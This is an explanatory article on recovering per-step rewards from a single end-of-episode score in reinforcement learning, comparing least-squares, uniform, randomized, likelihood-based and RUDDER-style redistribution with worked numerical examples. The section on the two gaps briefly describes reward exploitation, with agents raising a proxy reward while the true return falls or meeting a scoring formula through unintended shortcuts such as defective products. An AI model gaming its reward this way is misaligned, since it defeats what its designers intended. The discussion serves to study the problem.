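# Recovering step-by-step rewards from delayed feedback, and how far the recovered rewards can be trusted

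## Learning when the only score comes at the end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to high scores. In the textbook version, the program receives a score after every action. In many practical problems, it receives a single score after hundreds of actions, with no indication of which actions earned it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have developed methods that turn this final score into a score for every step, and then train the program on those reconstructed scores. It is less settled whether a program trained this way still pursues what the final score measured.

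### States, actions, rewards and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* s (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), the agent picks an *action* a (how hard to drive each motor), and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The agent also receives a number, the *reward*. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, or trajectory, and the total reward of an episode is its *return*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the agent's task as finding a policy that maximizes expected return.

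Many algorithms maximise a slightly different quantity. They shrink a reward that lies k steps in the future by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and add up the results:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1 this is the plain total, which is what *return* means when no discount is mentioned. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 999 steps away for about 0.004%. Discounting makes the computation easier, but *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that it also gives actions close to a reward more credit than distant ones, regardless of which actions contributed to it.

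To improve its policy, the agent needs to know how good each action is. The usual measure is the *value* q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Learning consists mostly of estimating these values.

### One late score

Under *episodic feedback*, the agent sees only the return, at the end of the episode. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this to Go, where the result arrives after the last stone. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give the example of a program that designs a molecule through a series of modifications, where nobody can evaluate the molecule until the last one. The problem has recently appeared in language models too. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, describes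 agents that make a long sequence of tool calls. Only a handful of the calls change anything, but training credits them all equally. *RREDCoT* (2026) deals with reasoning models that earn a 0 or a 1 for an entire chain of thought.

Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish delayed rewards from *sparse* ones, which are often confused with them. A reward is delayed when actions affect the outcome, perhaps all the time, but the effect shows only later. It is sparse when the outcome stays the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases. A robot that learns at the end of a run how far it got has a delayed reward, since almost every push of a leg changed the distance. An agent that scores only if it finds one particular cell in a large maze has a sparse reward. The difference matters here because if every episode so far has returned zero, there is no score to spread over the earlier steps,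 and the agent needs better exploration instead.

Delay alone is bad enough, and it hurts the two standard ways of estimating values differently.

*Temporal-difference learning* updates an estimate after every step. The agent adds the latest reward to its own estimate of the value at the next step, and moves its estimate for the current step a fraction α of the way towards that sum, called the target. As Pignatelli and colleagues explain, this reduces random noise but introduces bias, because the target is wrong if the estimate for the next step is wrong. With a single late score, nearly all the targets start out wrong. Suppose that all estimates begin at zero, the final score is 100 and α is 0.1. After the first episode, only the last state-action pair has a non-zero estimate, which is 10. In the second episode, the pair before it moves to 1, and in the third, the pair before that moves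 to 0.1.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version. A pair i steps before the end gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and the size of that update is αⁱ⁺¹ times the final reward. In the example above, the first update ten steps back is a billionth of a point. Later episodes add to the estimates, but the number of updates needed to remove the bias grows exponentially with the delay. A standard remedy, *eligibility traces*, passes a reward back over many steps at once, but the share that gets through is multiplied by a constant λ at each step. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, less than 0.003% of the reward reaches a pair 100 steps back. These results apply to updates that the agent makes as it goes along. An algorithm that stores old steps and replays them can carry a reward back faster than one step per episode, though still through the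 same chain of initially wrong estimates.

*Monte Carlo learning* doesn't use the chain. The agent waits until the episode ends and uses the actual return as its estimate of how good each action was. This estimate is right on average, but any single return also includes the effects of everything else that happened. If each of 1,000 steps adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, returns have a standard deviation of about 32. If one first action is worth 1 point more than its alternative, the agent then needs roughly 8,000 episodes with each action for that difference to equal two standard errors.

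Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that randomness at one step adds to the variance of the estimate for every earlier state-action pair that can lead there, weighted only by the chance of getting there. The number of such pairs can at first grow exponentially with the number of steps back. One of their test tasks, "The Choice", isolates this effect. The agent picks the left or right branch at the root of a tree, and chance decides the rest of the path. Every node on the path adds to a total that the agent sees only at the leaf. Nearly all the variation in that total comes from sources other than the agent's one decision.

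Both difficulties shrink if the reward arrives soon after the action that earned it. This motivates *reward redistribution*, any procedure that spreads an episode's return over its steps. The agent then trains on these per-step numbers, called the *proxy reward*, as if the environment had supplied them.

### The assumption that the score is a sum

If the final score could be any function whatever of the episode, redistribution would be close to hopeless. In the worst case, Ren and colleagues note, the agent would have to try out every possible episode, and the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length. So most methods assume some structure, and nearly always the same one: behind the score of an episode with n steps there is a hidden step reward R(s,a) such that

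return ≈ R(s₁,a₁) + R(s₂,a₂) + … + R(sₙ,aₙ).

This combines two assumptions, that the score adds up over steps and that each step's contribution depends only on the state and action at that step.

Some objectives are clearly sums over steps. The distance a robot runs is the sum of the distances it covers in each step, and the time a vehicle takes to reach its destination is a sum to which every step adds one unit. Ren and colleagues also mention the number of products a plant makes in a given period. In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) go further, assuming that the sum is exact and stating without evidence that this holds in most cases. Some scores are not sums, such as a grade for the worst moment of a drive, and the molecule above does not obviously fit the assumption either.

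### The standard test

Most experiments in this field use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The standard tasks, such as Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, give a reward at every step. In the modified version, the simulator still computes these rewards, but the agent receives zero at every step except the last, when it receives their sum. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah always runs to the limit, while most of the other walking tasks can stop early, typically because the robot has fallen. Ren and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use this set-up and train the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that keeps a large store of past steps and learns from them repeatedly.

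The withheld number is the *true step reward*. Researchers can afterwards check the proxy reward against it, or compare the trained agent with one that saw the true step reward all along. These checks are possible only in a benchmark. The test also somewhat favors the methods, because they assume that the final score is a sum of step rewards, which is true here by construction but might not hold in practice.

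The shortage of scores still makes learning hard. Ren and colleagues let SAC store up to a million steps. If the episodes run to full length, a million steps come with only a thousand returns, and many different proxy rewards fit them.

### Three standards of fidelity

People mean at least three things when they say a method has recovered the reward, and a proxy reward can meet one of these standards but fail another.

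One standard for a proxy reward is that it gives the same returns as the original reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two reward schemes *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return under both. If every episode also has the same total reward under both, the schemes are *strictly return-equivalent*. Return-equivalent schemes have the same optimal policies, and *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the corresponding result for agents that see only part of the state.

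Return-equivalence guarantees that the best policies stay the same, but not that an agent will find one quickly. The scheme with 999 zeros and a lump sum at the end is strictly return-equivalent to the true step reward, yet agents struggle to learn from it. The guarantee also applies only to undiscounted returns. Suppose the proxy reward places one policy's return of 10 entirely on the first step and another policy's return of 12 entirely on step 100. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the first policy at 10 and the second at about 4.4, so it prefers the worse one, even though the proxy reward preserves both totals. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume γ = 1 for their learning algorithms, whereas Ren and colleagues train their agents with γ = 0.99.

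A looser standard requires only that the proxy reward give the *same ranking of policies* as the true reward. Doubling every proxy reward changes the returns but not which policies are better, so an agent looking for the best policy loses nothing. There is a good argument for this standard. Pignatelli and colleagues define a goal as an ordering that specifies which courses of events are at least as good as which others, and they treat reward as a way to express that ordering. The agent needs only the best policy to be ranked first, but in practice it works through a long series of mediocre policies before finding it. If the proxy reward ranks those wrongly, the agent may never find the best one.

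The strictest standard is the *same step rewards*, which requires the proxy reward to equal the true step reward for every state and action. A proxy reward that meets this standard also gives the same returns and the same ranking, even with discounting. The reverse does not hold, as the lump sum shows. An agent can behave well without this exact agreement, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the proxy reward to tell how much each action earned.

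### Two gaps

All of these standards compare the proxy reward with the score, or with the step rewards behind the score, so they don't show whether the score was worth maximising.

An agent trained on a proxy reward can fail to do what its designer wanted for two reasons. First, the proxy reward can differ from the return. If the difference is large, the agent can raise the proxy reward while the true return stagnates or falls, which is called *reward exploitation*. Second, the return can differ from the designer's intention. For example, if a plant manager scores an agent by the number of products made, the agent may produce many defective ones, and a proxy reward that matched the score exactly would not fix this.

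Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which handwritten rewards led to behaviour that nobody wanted, because the agent found a shortcut that satisfied the formula without doing what the designer intended. They doubt that a designer can foresee all such side effects, which is part of their case for learning the proxy reward from the environment's own feedback rather than writing it by hand. Learning the proxy reward does remove one source of error, the handwritten per-step formula. But the method takes the final score as given, so even a perfect redistribution would preserve any flaws in that score.

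The gap exists even in the robot tasks. Lin and colleagues describe the main goal in several of them as moving forward as fast as possible within the time limit, and say the episode's score "mainly" reflects forward motion. So they plot their proxy reward against the robot's forward displacement, and show the true step reward alongside. A high true return in such an experiment is evidence that the proxy reward helped the agent score well under the benchmark's formula, but it can't show how well that formula captures good running.

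### A small data set

The following example can be worked out by hand. An agent has three possible moves, X, Y and Z, and the reward for each step depends only on the move. The true rewards are 1 for X, 1 for Y and 2 for Z. The agent has completed three episodes of four moves each. It observes its moves and each episode's return, but not the last column.

| Episode | Return | True step rewards |
|---|---|---|
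| XYXY | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| XYZZ | 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| ZZZZ | 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

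## Methods that split the return by regression

Each row of this table is an equation. If x, y and z are the rewards for the three moves, the episodes give 2x + 2y = 4, x + y + 2z = 6 and 4z = 8. So z = 2 and x + y = 2, but the data don't determine x and y individually, because X and Y occur equally often in every episode. One family of methods treats all redistribution as a regression problem like this one, with known returns and unknown step rewards. These methods fit the step rewards differently, and the choice of method changes the rewards a good deal.

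### Least squares

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, worked out the method for environments with a finite list of states and actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car. A person might agree to grade a whole drive, but would probably refuse to grade every moment of it. Efroni and colleagues count how often each state-action pair occurs in an episode, and look for the rewards that make this quantity as small as possible:

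sum over episodes of (return − sum of counts × rewards)² + λ × (sum of squared rewards)

The method uses squared error because returns are usually noisy, so the equations rarely hold exactly. The term with λ, a small positive number, pulls all rewards towards zero and ensures that there is exactly one solution. On the X-Y-Z data, λ = 1 gives about 0.92 for X and Y and 1.92 for Z, and as λ shrinks the results approach 1, 1 and 2. X and Y come out right only by luck, because the λ term splits their total of 2 equally and would do the same if the true rewards were 0 and 2.

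The counts come from the episodes that actually happened, so an agent's ignorance of how its environment behaves doesn't distort the reward estimate. Efroni and colleagues point out that such an agent would make mistakes if it instead used the counts it expected a policy to produce.

Counting doesn't work for a simulated robot, whose joint angles practically never repeat exactly. Ren and colleagues therefore write the same idea with a neural network R̂, which takes one state and one action and outputs one number, the proxy reward. Training adjusts the network to minimise

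average over stored episodes of (return − (R̂(s₁,a₁) + R̂(s₂,a₂) + … + R̂(s_T,a_T)))²

where T is the number of steps in the episode. This is *least-squares return decomposition*. There is no target for any single step, only for the sum.

Suppose the predictions for an episode add up to 90 and the return was 100. Training by gradient descent then uses the same error of 10 to raise the predicted reward of every step in the episode, including the bad ones. A single episode doesn't show which of its steps earned more, so that information has to come from comparing episodes. If a kind of step also appears in low-scoring episodes, training on those episodes lowers its predicted reward. On the X-Y-Z data, if all predictions start at zero, the first update over the three episodes raises Z about three times as far as X or Y, and later updates bring the ratio down to the correct value of 2. If all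 episodes looked alike, the method couldn't tell which steps earned more, however many episodes the agent had stored.

### Fitting the reward while the agent learns

The episodes come from the agent itself, so the program has to learn the reward and the policy together. The loop that Ren and colleagues use is typical:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy and stores it along with its return.
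2. The program draws a few stored episodes at random, compares their predicted and actual returns, and adjusts the reward network to reduce the error.
3. The agent improves its policy with SAC, using the network's current output as the reward for each step.

Then the loop starts again. In step 3, the agent uses the latest version of the network even for old time steps, so their rewards keep changing.

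This loop can correct some of its own errors. If the network overrates a movement, the agent will do more of it, the new episodes will score worse than predicted, and the next fits will lower the reward for that movement. An agent trained on a proxy reward that was fitted once and then frozen would get no such correction. But the correction may be slow, because the agent updates its policy after every step, while new episodes change the fitting data only gradually. If the store holds a million steps and each episode lasts 1,000, ten episodes of exploiting an overrated movement make up only 1% of the data used to fit the reward.

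### Giving every step an equal share

In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) present Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), which uses no reward network. Its proxy reward for a state-action pair is the average return of all past episodes that contain the pair. They describe this as *uniform redistribution*, in which every step of an episode gets an equal share of the return, and a pair that occurs in several episodes gets the average of its shares.

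On the X-Y-Z data, every step of XYXY gets 4/4 = 1, every step of XYZZ gets 6/4 = 1.5, and every step of ZZZZ gets 8/4 = 2. Averaging over all occurrences gives

- X: (1 + 1 + 1.5)/3 ≈ 1.17
- Y: the same, about 1.17
- Z: (1.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/6 ≈ 1.83

Z is still valued above X and Y, but the gap between Z and the others is 0.67 instead of the true 1. Sharing an episode with Z raises the estimates for X and Y, and sharing an episode with them lowers the estimate for Z. The proxy returns of the three episodes are 4.67, 6 and 7.33 instead of 4, 6 and 8, so good episodes look worse than they were and bad ones look better.

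Even the ranking is correct only because of which episodes this data set contains. If we add a fourth episode, WZZZ, in which the new move W earns nothing, the return is 6. Uniform redistribution gives W a reward of 6/4 = 1.5, which ranks it above X and Y even though it is worth less than either. Least squares correctly gives W a reward of 0, because the three Zs account for the whole 6. Uniform redistribution can't distinguish actions that contribute to a high return from actions that only occur mostly in high-return episodes.

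Gangwani and colleagues don't present the method as bookkeeping, however. They derive it from a change in what the agent maximises. Normally, each episode counts with its own return. They replace that return with the average return of other episodes that cross it. To compute this average, one picks a step from the agent's episode, with earlier steps more likely, then draws an episode from past data that contains the same state and action, and takes its return. With the probability of picking step t proportional to γᵗ, the new objective is, up to a constant factor,

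expected value of g(s₀,a₀) + γg(s₁,a₁) + γ²g(s₂,a₂) + …

where g(s,a) is the average return of past episodes that contain (s,a). This has the form of an ordinary discounted return with g as the reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

This objective still differs from the true return, and Gangwani and colleagues don't prove that maximising it leads to the best policy. They offer an analogy with the cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique that repeatedly keeps the best candidates from a population and draws new ones similar to them. An agent that prefers actions from high-scoring episodes will tend to score better than its past average, and the new episodes raise that average in turn. The analogy plausibly explains why the agent improves, but not where the improvement stops. They leave a proof of convergence to future work.

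Gangwani and colleagues illustrate this in a 50 × 50 grid, where the agent has 150 steps to get from a starting point to a goal and receives only a final score, the negative of its remaining distance from the goal. After 15,000 episodes, the proxy reward pointed in sensible directions along the diagonal from start to goal but remained imprecise in the two corners away from it. They consider this harmless because the agent has no reason to go there. That seems right for this task, but it means the proxy reward is a guide to one route and can't serve as a general record of what each action earns.

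#### The version for robots

When states are continuous, almost no state-action pair occurs twice, so there are no repeated returns to average. The SAC version of IRCR therefore stores each step with the return of its episode and uses that return as the step's reward. The averaging happens indirectly, because the value network gives similar estimates for similar states and actions. The calculation above corresponds to this version, since it counts a move every time it occurs. The version for small environments counts an episode only once for each pair it contains, which would give 1.25 for X and Y and 1.75 for Z.

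Before using the returns, Gangwani and colleagues rescale them so that the worst episode so far has a return of 0 and the best has a return of 1. They argue that only the relative sizes of the rewards matter. If all episodes have the same length, the rescaling itself does not change how episodes rank, since subtracting a constant from every step lowers every episode's total by the same amount.

If episodes can end early, a worse episode can earn more total proxy reward than a better one. Suppose a vehicle loses one point per step until it arrives, and its trips so far took 10, 50 and 100 steps. The returns are −10, −50 and −100, and the rescaled returns are 1, 0.56 and 0. Every step of the 50-step trip now earns 0.56, about 28 in total, while the 10-step trip earns only 10 in total. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't reverse this order. The problem arises because the proxy reward is never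 negative, so extra steps never lower an episode's total. In Hopper or Walker2d, where an episode usually ends early because the robot fell over, this error probably helps, so these tasks are a rather lenient test of the method in this respect.

### Predicting the return from a sample of steps

Least squares handles the WZZZ episode correctly, but it takes a lot of computation. To use a single return, the program has to run the reward network on every step of the episode. An episode can last up to 1,000 steps in the MuJoCo tasks and, according to Ren and colleagues, more than 20,000 in the video game Pong. By comparison, networks usually train on only a few hundred examples at a time.

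Their solution, *randomized return decomposition* (RRD), works like an opinion poll. The program draws K of the T steps at random, adds up their proxy rewards and multiplies by T/K to estimate the total. With K = 64 and T = 1,000, it adds up 64 rewards and multiplies by 15.6. The loss is the squared difference between the actual return and this estimate:

(return − (T/K) × sum of R̂ over the K sampled steps)²

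In the MuJoCo experiments, each update of the reward network uses four such samples from up to four different episodes. The samples total 256 steps, about a quarter of one full episode.

The estimate is right on average, so one might expect the sampling errors to cancel out over many updates. They don't, because the loss squares them. Write G for the return, S for the sum of all T proxy rewards, and Ŝ for the estimate from the sample. Then

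(G − Ŝ)² = (G − S)² + 2(G − S)(S − Ŝ) + (S − Ŝ)²

Averaging over all possible samples leaves the first term, the ordinary least-squares loss, unchanged because it doesn't depend on the sample. The middle term vanishes because Ŝ equals S on average, and the last term becomes the variance of Ŝ.

This variance follows from a standard result about sampling. If the T proxy rewards in an episode have variance V, the mean of K of them, drawn without repetition, has variance (V/K) × (1 − (K−1)/(T−1)). The estimate Ŝ is T times that mean, so its variance is T² times as large. Altogether,

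average RRD loss = least-squares loss + T² × V × (1/K) × (1 − (K−1)/(T−1))

So RRD minimises the least-squares loss plus a penalty for variation in the proxy reward within an episode. The strength of the penalty depends on K. The last column below assumes that the proxy rewards within an episode have a standard deviation of 0.5, and gives the error in the predicted return that would produce a least-squares loss equal to the penalty.

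| K (with T = 1,000) | Factor on the variance V | Equivalent error in the return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| 8 | about 124,000 | 176 |
| 64 | about 14,600 | 60 |
| 128 | about 6,800 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

At K = T, the sample is the whole episode, the penalty is zero, and RRD is plain least squares. At K = 1, it is uniform redistribution. A single step, multiplied by T, then has to predict the entire return by itself. The best that the network can do for a given state and action is to output the average of return/T over the occasions on which that pair came up, which is the same calculation as for 1.17 and 1.83 above. (If episodes differ in length, Ren and colleagues show that the result is a weighted average in which longer episodes count more.) Values of K in between give a compromise. On the X-Y-Z data, where T = 4, minimising the average loss gives:

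| K | Reward for X and for Y | Reward for Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| 4 | any two numbers that add up to 2 | 2 |

For K below 4, the penalty splits the 2 points equally between X and Y, because an unequal split adds variance without improving the fit. But the penalty also pulls Z towards the others.

Ren and colleagues consider the penalty an advantage because some of the many proxy rewards that fit the returns are useless for training, and the penalty favours smooth ones. To test whether the method's performance comes from the penalty or the sampling, they also built a version without the penalty. It estimates the variance from the sampled steps and subtracts it from the loss, which on average leaves the plain least-squares loss and takes about the same amount of computation. The version with the penalty trained better agents in most of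 their tasks.

This argument is sensible if the true reward is smooth, as it is for a running robot that covers a similar distance in each step. If the reward is concentrated in a few steps, the penalty favors incorrect step rewards. Suppose an episode of 1,000 steps has a return of 100, all earned in one step. The correct step rewards have a variance of about 10, so with K = 64 their average loss is about 146,000. A proxy reward of 0.1 for every step has a loss of 0, and even a proxy reward of 0 for every step, which misses the return entirely, has a loss of only 10,000. On a task with one decisive moment, this training would strongly push the network to spread that moment's reward across other steps, and the returns it predicts from whole episodes could still look reasonable.

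### Adding a measure of uncertainty

All of these methods produce a single number for each step, with no indication of how reliable it is. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) treats each step reward as a random quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For every state and action, a network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that distribution. Xiao and Jiao train the network by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the one that makes the observed data most probable.

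Maximum likelihood needs an observed reward for each step, and there isn't one. Xiao and Jiao construct a substitute, the *leave-one-out target*. For step i, it is what remains of the return after subtracting the rewards of all the other steps, with those rewards drawn at random from the network's own distributions:

target for step i = return − sum of the sampled rewards of all other steps

The loss for each step is then, up to a constant,

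log σ + (target − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalizes a mean that is far from the target, but penalizes it less when σ is large. The first term stops the network from making σ large everywhere. Xiao and Jiao also derive a version with a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve for rewards that stray further in one direction than the other.

The X-Y-Z data show how the targets behave. Suppose the current means are the uniform ones, 1.83 for Z and 1.17 for X and Y, and for simplicity use these means in place of random draws. In ZZZZ, three of the moves account for 5.5 of the 8 points, so the target for the remaining one is 2.5. Its mean is 1.83, so it is 0.67 too low. But 0.67 is also the error for the whole episode, 8 − 7.33, and all four moves have this same error. This is true in general. Without the random draws,

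target − μ = return − sum of all the means

for every step of an episode. So if σ is fixed at 1, adding up the losses of the T steps gives T/2 times the squared error of the predicted return. With episodes of equal length this is the least-squares loss again, and Xiao and Jiao prove that least squares is a special case of their method.

It also means that the leave-one-out target adds no information about individual steps, even though it looks like a separate observation for each one. The evidence is still one return per episode. A large σ for a step mainly indicates that the network predicts returns poorly for episodes containing such steps. It is weak evidence that the step's own reward is uncertain.

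This gives less weight in training to episodes whose score the network predicts badly. The weighting helps if the errors come from noise in the score, but if they come from a mistake in the proxy reward, it reduces the influence of the episodes that could have corrected that mistake.

### Correlated steps

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, have since revised the method. The main change is that step rewards are no longer independent of each other. Xiao and Yu model the reward as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. It consists of a mean function, for which they again use a neural network, and a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the rewards of any two steps are correlated. Their main kernel is

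k = σ_f² × exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the two state-action pairs and σ_f² sets the overall amount of variation. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Two nearly identical steps should have nearly the same reward, while the rewards of two very different steps tell little about each other.

Several other things changed along with this. The separate standard deviation for each step is gone, and all steps now share three numbers, σ_f, ℓ and a noise level σ_ε. The leave-one-out targets use the means of the other steps instead of random draws, and the program holds the targets fixed while it adjusts the network. The loss for an episode is now

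½ eᵀK⁻¹e + ½ log det K

up to a constant. Here e is the list of differences between targets and means, and K is the table of correlations between all pairs of steps, with σ_ε² added on the diagonal. The first term measures the misfit, taking into account which steps should err together, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. If K is the identity matrix, so that no two steps are correlated, the second term is zero and the first is T/2 times the squared error of the return. Least squares is a special case here too.

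Xiao and Yu motivate the change by showing that consecutive rewards in HalfCheetah are correlated, and they criticise earlier methods for assuming that step rewards are independent. The criticism is only partly fair, because least squares can produce an estimate without that assumption. A reward network also tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its rewards for consecutive steps will usually be correlated even without a kernel.

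The kernel changes how training spreads a correction over the steps. Suppose the predicted return for the sequence of moves XYZZ is 1 point too low, and the kernel treats the two Zs as almost perfectly correlated and different moves as unrelated. Least squares would raise the estimate for Z twice as far as the one for X, because Z occurs twice. The Gaussian-process version halves the correction for each Z, so X, Y and Z all move by about the same amount. For a walking robot, hundreds of similar strides should therefore share a correction, and an unusual movement should receive a larger correction than each of those strides.

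Xiao and Yu describe this as pooling the prediction errors of related steps, so that errors at later steps can inform the estimates for earlier ones. But when the program constructs their targets, all steps of an episode have the same error, as in the ZZZZ example, so there is only one error to pool. The kernel adds an assumption about which steps belong together, but no evidence about their rewards.

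This also makes it doubtful that the program can learn a good kernel from the data. Xiao and Yu adjust ℓ, σ_f and σ_ε by maximum likelihood along with the network, and expect this to find the right degree of smoothness. But the errors within an episode are all equal, so the kernel that fits them best treats all steps as nearly interchangeable, whatever the true rewards are. In their experiments, the best starting value of ℓ differed between tasks, so evidently it still has to be chosen well.

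The kernel also brings back the heavy computation that RRD was designed to avoid. Processing the full table of correlations takes work that grows with the cube of the episode's length, or roughly a billion operations for an episode of 1,000 steps. Xiao and Yu keep this manageable by updating the reward model only every 100 steps, with four episodes at a time.

They say that the model's uncertainty guards against overconfident rewards in places the agent has rarely visited. It can do so only by influencing the fit, because SAC receives only the mean as its reward. SAC therefore treats a very uncertain reward the same as a well-supported one of the same size.

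## Methods that read credit from a model of the whole episode

A regression on states and actions assigns the same reward to the same step, whatever happened before it, which doesn't suit every score. For example, if an examiner grades a drive by its worst moment, one bad turn lowers the grade but an equally bad turn later doesn't lower it further, so no fixed penalty for a bad turn is correct. Another family of methods trains a model to predict an episode's return from its full sequence of steps, then works out how much each step contributed to the prediction.

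### Paying for changes in the forecast

The best-known of these methods is RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. After every step, the LSTM predicts the final return, and the proxy reward for that step is the change in the prediction. If the prediction rises from 40 to 55 when the agent picks up a key, that step gets a proxy reward of 15. The agent then gets zero for each step it takes toward the door if the prediction stays at 55.

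Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the predictions after each of the n steps, and let the prediction before the episode be 0. The proxy rewards then add up to

p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ

because every prediction except the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total is the return that the network predicts at the end of the episode.

The actual return usually differs a little from the last prediction. If the last prediction is 92 and the return is 100, RUDDER adds the missing 8 points as an extra reward after the last step. This correction gives every episode the same total as before, so the new rewards are strictly return-equivalent to the old ones no matter how bad the predictions are. This holds even for a network that always predicts 0, because the correction is then the original lump sum. The predictions still matter because they determine how early the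 agent receives reward.

This scheme doesn't require the score to be a sum over steps. For the drive graded by its worst moment, the prediction drops at the first bad turn but not at a later, equally bad one, which is correct because the second turn doesn't lower the score.

### Optimal redistribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* if, after every step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. An agent trained on such rewards only has to average the rewards that immediately follow an action to find out how good it is. This largely removes both problems with late scores (slow updates and noisy returns).

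They prove that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward for each step is

q(sₜ,aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

where q is the value of a state-action pair in the original problem, also called its Q-value. All the reward in that problem comes at the end, so q is simply the expected final score given the current state and action. (The state has to record whatever earlier steps contributed, or the current pair wouldn't be enough to predict the score.)

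One direction of the proof uses another telescoping sum. If the reward at each step is the change in q from the previous step, then the rewards after step t add up to q at the last step minus q at step t. Since q at step t is the expected final score as of step t, it equals the expected value of q at the last step, so the expected sum of later rewards is zero. For the other direction, suppose that the expected sum of later rewards is always zero. Then the rewards up to step t must already account for the whole expected score, q(sₜ,aₜ), and the rewards up to step t−1 must account for q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁). The average reward at step t is therefore the difference between the two.

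RUDDER's predictions are estimates of q, so its proxy rewards are optimal if the network is perfect, but the X-Y-Z data show that they still differ from the true step rewards. Suppose the agent picks each of its three moves with probability 1/3, so that the average true reward per move is 4/3. If it opens with X, the expected return is 1 + 3 × 4/3 = 5, and RUDDER assigns all 5 points to the opening step. Each later step's proxy reward is its true reward minus 4/3.

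| Episode | True step rewards | Optimal redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| XYXY | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
| XYZZ | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5, −0.33, 0.67, 0.67 |
| ZZZZ | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |

The totals are right, and at any given step Z earns exactly 1 point more than X, so the agent will learn to prefer it. But the numbers don't show what each move earned. They make X look usually harmful, when it is worth a point every time. RUDDER is designed to redistribute rewards this way, so it fails the strictest standard of fidelity.

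The rewards also depend on the policy. Once the agent always plays Z, the sequence ZZZZ earns 8, 0, 0, 0, because a good forecaster would expect every move after the first. The network has to keep learning as the agent improves, and because it trains on stored episodes, its forecasts always lag somewhat behind the current policy.

Under an optimal redistribution, each later reward, and not just their sum, has an expectation of zero, so discounting these rewards does not change the expected return. A policy's actions therefore keep their correct order under any discount factor, which is not true of return-equivalent schemes in general.

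### The watch-repair shop

Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the idea with a shop that buys broken watches, repairs them and sells them. The shop knows the sale price of each brand, but not what the repair and the delivery will cost. Selvakumar ran this example as an experiment with four brands. The agent decides at the start whether to repair a watch, and if it does, the profit or loss arrives 50 steps later. During those steps, two counters track delivery conditions. One goes up with a probability of 10% per step and costs 0.1 each time, and the other goes up with a probability of 5% and costs 7 each time. On average they cost 0.5 + 17.5 = 18. The expected profits follow from the other averages:

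| Brand | Sale price | Repair | Brand's own delivery cost | General delivery cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 28 | 4 | 2.5 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 5 | 4.5 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 24.5 | 18 | 18 | −1.5 |

So the agent should repair only brands 1 and 2. This is hard to learn because the expensive counter gives profits a standard deviation of about 11. An agent that just averages its profits would need to repair more than 200 watches of brand 0 before the average loss of 1.5 equalled two standard errors.

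Suppose that RUDDER's network predicts perfectly, and the agent repairs a watch of brand 1. The prediction becomes 3.5, and the repair earns 3.5 immediately. The prediction includes an expected delivery cost of 0.36 for each later step (0.35 from the expensive counter and 0.01 from the cheap one). If neither counter moves, the prediction rises by 0.36, and the step earns that amount. If only the expensive counter moves, the step earns 0.36 − 7 = −6.64. The rewards for these later steps average zero, as an optimal redistribution requires.

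If the expensive counter goes up four times in this episode and the cheap one five times, the 50 steps together earn 50 × 0.36 − 4 × 7 − 5 × 0.1 = −10.5. Adding the 3.5 for the repair gives a total of −7. If the repair also cost 1 more than usual, the actual return is −8, and the correction at the end is −1. Monte Carlo learning would record −8 for the decision to repair, whereas RUDDER records the correct value, 3.5.

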